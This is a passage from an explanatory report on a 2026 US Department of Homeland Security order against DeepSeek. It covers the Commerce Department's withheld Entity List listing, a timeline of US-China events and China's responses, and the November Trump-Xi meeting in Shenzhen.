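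It is less clear whether China has a written rule against foreign AI in its own agencies. Coverage of the DeepSeek dispute does not mention one, though officials could have issued one internally. Such a rule would make little difference to hosted services, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in mainland China. It would matter more for American open-weight models, which a Chinese agency could download.

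China has restricted the government's use of foreign software. In 2014 its central purchasing office barred Windows 8 from new government computers. That year officials also reportedly dropped the antivirus companies Symantec and Kaspersky from a list of approved suppliers, three years before DHS acted against Kaspersky.

### The blacklisting that did not happen

The United States had considered a measure that would have hurt DeepSeek more. In 2025, a committee of officials from several departments approved adding the company to the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (June 16, 2026). Exports to a listed company need a licence, which the government usually refuses. But Commerce never published the listing, and it was also holding back listings for more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged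 as security risks.

Commerce added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and June 26, 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). The reason for the pause is less well documented. Unnamed people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions. The department did not directly answer questions about the delay.

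Mullin issued the DHS order 38 days after the Reuters report. No official is known to have linked the order to Commerce's decision to hold back the listing, and different departments made the two decisions. The Council could have reviewed DeepSeek whatever Commerce was doing. The order may still have been a milder substitute for the listing, since it limits only what American agencies use and leaves DeepSeek free to buy American technology. The timing is consistent with this, because officials were probably already working on the order while Commerce was holding the listing back.

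### Events around the order

The table sets out the main events of 2026 and any known connection with the order.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known link to the DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|
| June 16 | Reuters reports the delayed blacklisting | None |
| June 22 | China bars 46 US companies from government purchasing | None; a response to the Pentagon's list |
| July 24 | Mullin issues the order | The order itself |
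| August 5 | China retaliates against two US agencies, including DHS | None; the complaint about DHS concerned forced labor |
| September | Trump and Xi agree on an AI safety channel | None |
| October 16 | China proposes new export controls on AI | None |
| October 19 | DHS makes the order public | Disclosure of the order |
| October 20 | The two Chinese ministries respond | Direct response |
| November 9 | China extends a suspension of measures against 11 US entities | None; linked to trade talks |
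| November 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | No reported mention |

China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, three days before the DHS order became public. The proposal therefore cannot have been a response to the disclosure. It also might not restrict DeepSeek's usual business much. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and does not cover access through apps or programming interfaces.

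The commerce ministry did not say which understandings between the presidents the order had disregarded. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mullin had issued the order two months earlier, so only its publication could have gone against anything agreed there. The ministry had made the same complaint about the Pentagon's list in June, citing an earlier meeting in Beijing, so it may have had no specific promise in mind.

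### Earlier retaliation

China sometimes follows a statement like this with action. MOFCOM condemned the Pentagon's June 8 additions in much the same terms, expressing "strong dissatisfaction" and accusing the United States of ignoring the presidents' consensus. Two weeks later, China imposed the purchasing ban on the 46 companies and export restrictions on ten American entities.

On July 31 DHS added more than 40 Chinese entities to its list of companies whose goods it bars from the United States over forced labor. Five days later MOFCOM announced countermeasures aimed at DHS and at the Federal Communications Commission, which had restricted Chinese routers, drones and other equipment. China tightened its controls on drone exports to the United States and opened a national security investigation into imported office printing and copying equipment. It also placed seven American entities on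 a list of targets for countermeasures, and the ministry described the measures as a whole as "restrained".

The ministry did not mention DeepSeek in its August statement, although Mullin had issued the order 12 days earlier. The omission is weak evidence that Chinese officials did not yet know about the order. If DHS had notified DeepSeek by then, as the law required, the company may have kept the news to itself. Alternatively, officials may have known but preferred not to raise a measure that the United States had not announced.

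### After October 20

No countermeasure tied to the DeepSeek order appears to have been reported by early December, more than six weeks after the ministry's threat. On November 9, China extended its suspension of trade and investment restrictions from an older dispute, covering 11 American entities, for two months from November 10, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The extension carried out an agreement from earlier trade talks and was not a concession over DeepSeek. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) dates those talks to September 20–23, about a month before the order became public.

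Chinese officials may have held back because the order did DeepSeek little commercial harm, or because Trump was due in Shenzhen within a month. No official has confirmed either explanation.

The summit also makes it less likely that DHS timed its disclosure for diplomatic reasons. Officials who wanted to protect the November meeting would have waited another month. They could have held the order until after the September summit, but the similar delay with Acronis suggests that the summit was not the reason.

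Trump and Xi met on November 19 during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That day, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. Published accounts of the meeting do not mention DeepSeek, though either side could have raised it in private.

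DHS does not appear to have amended the order since October or issued one against another Chinese AI developer, though Mullin could have signed one in the autumn that is not yet public.
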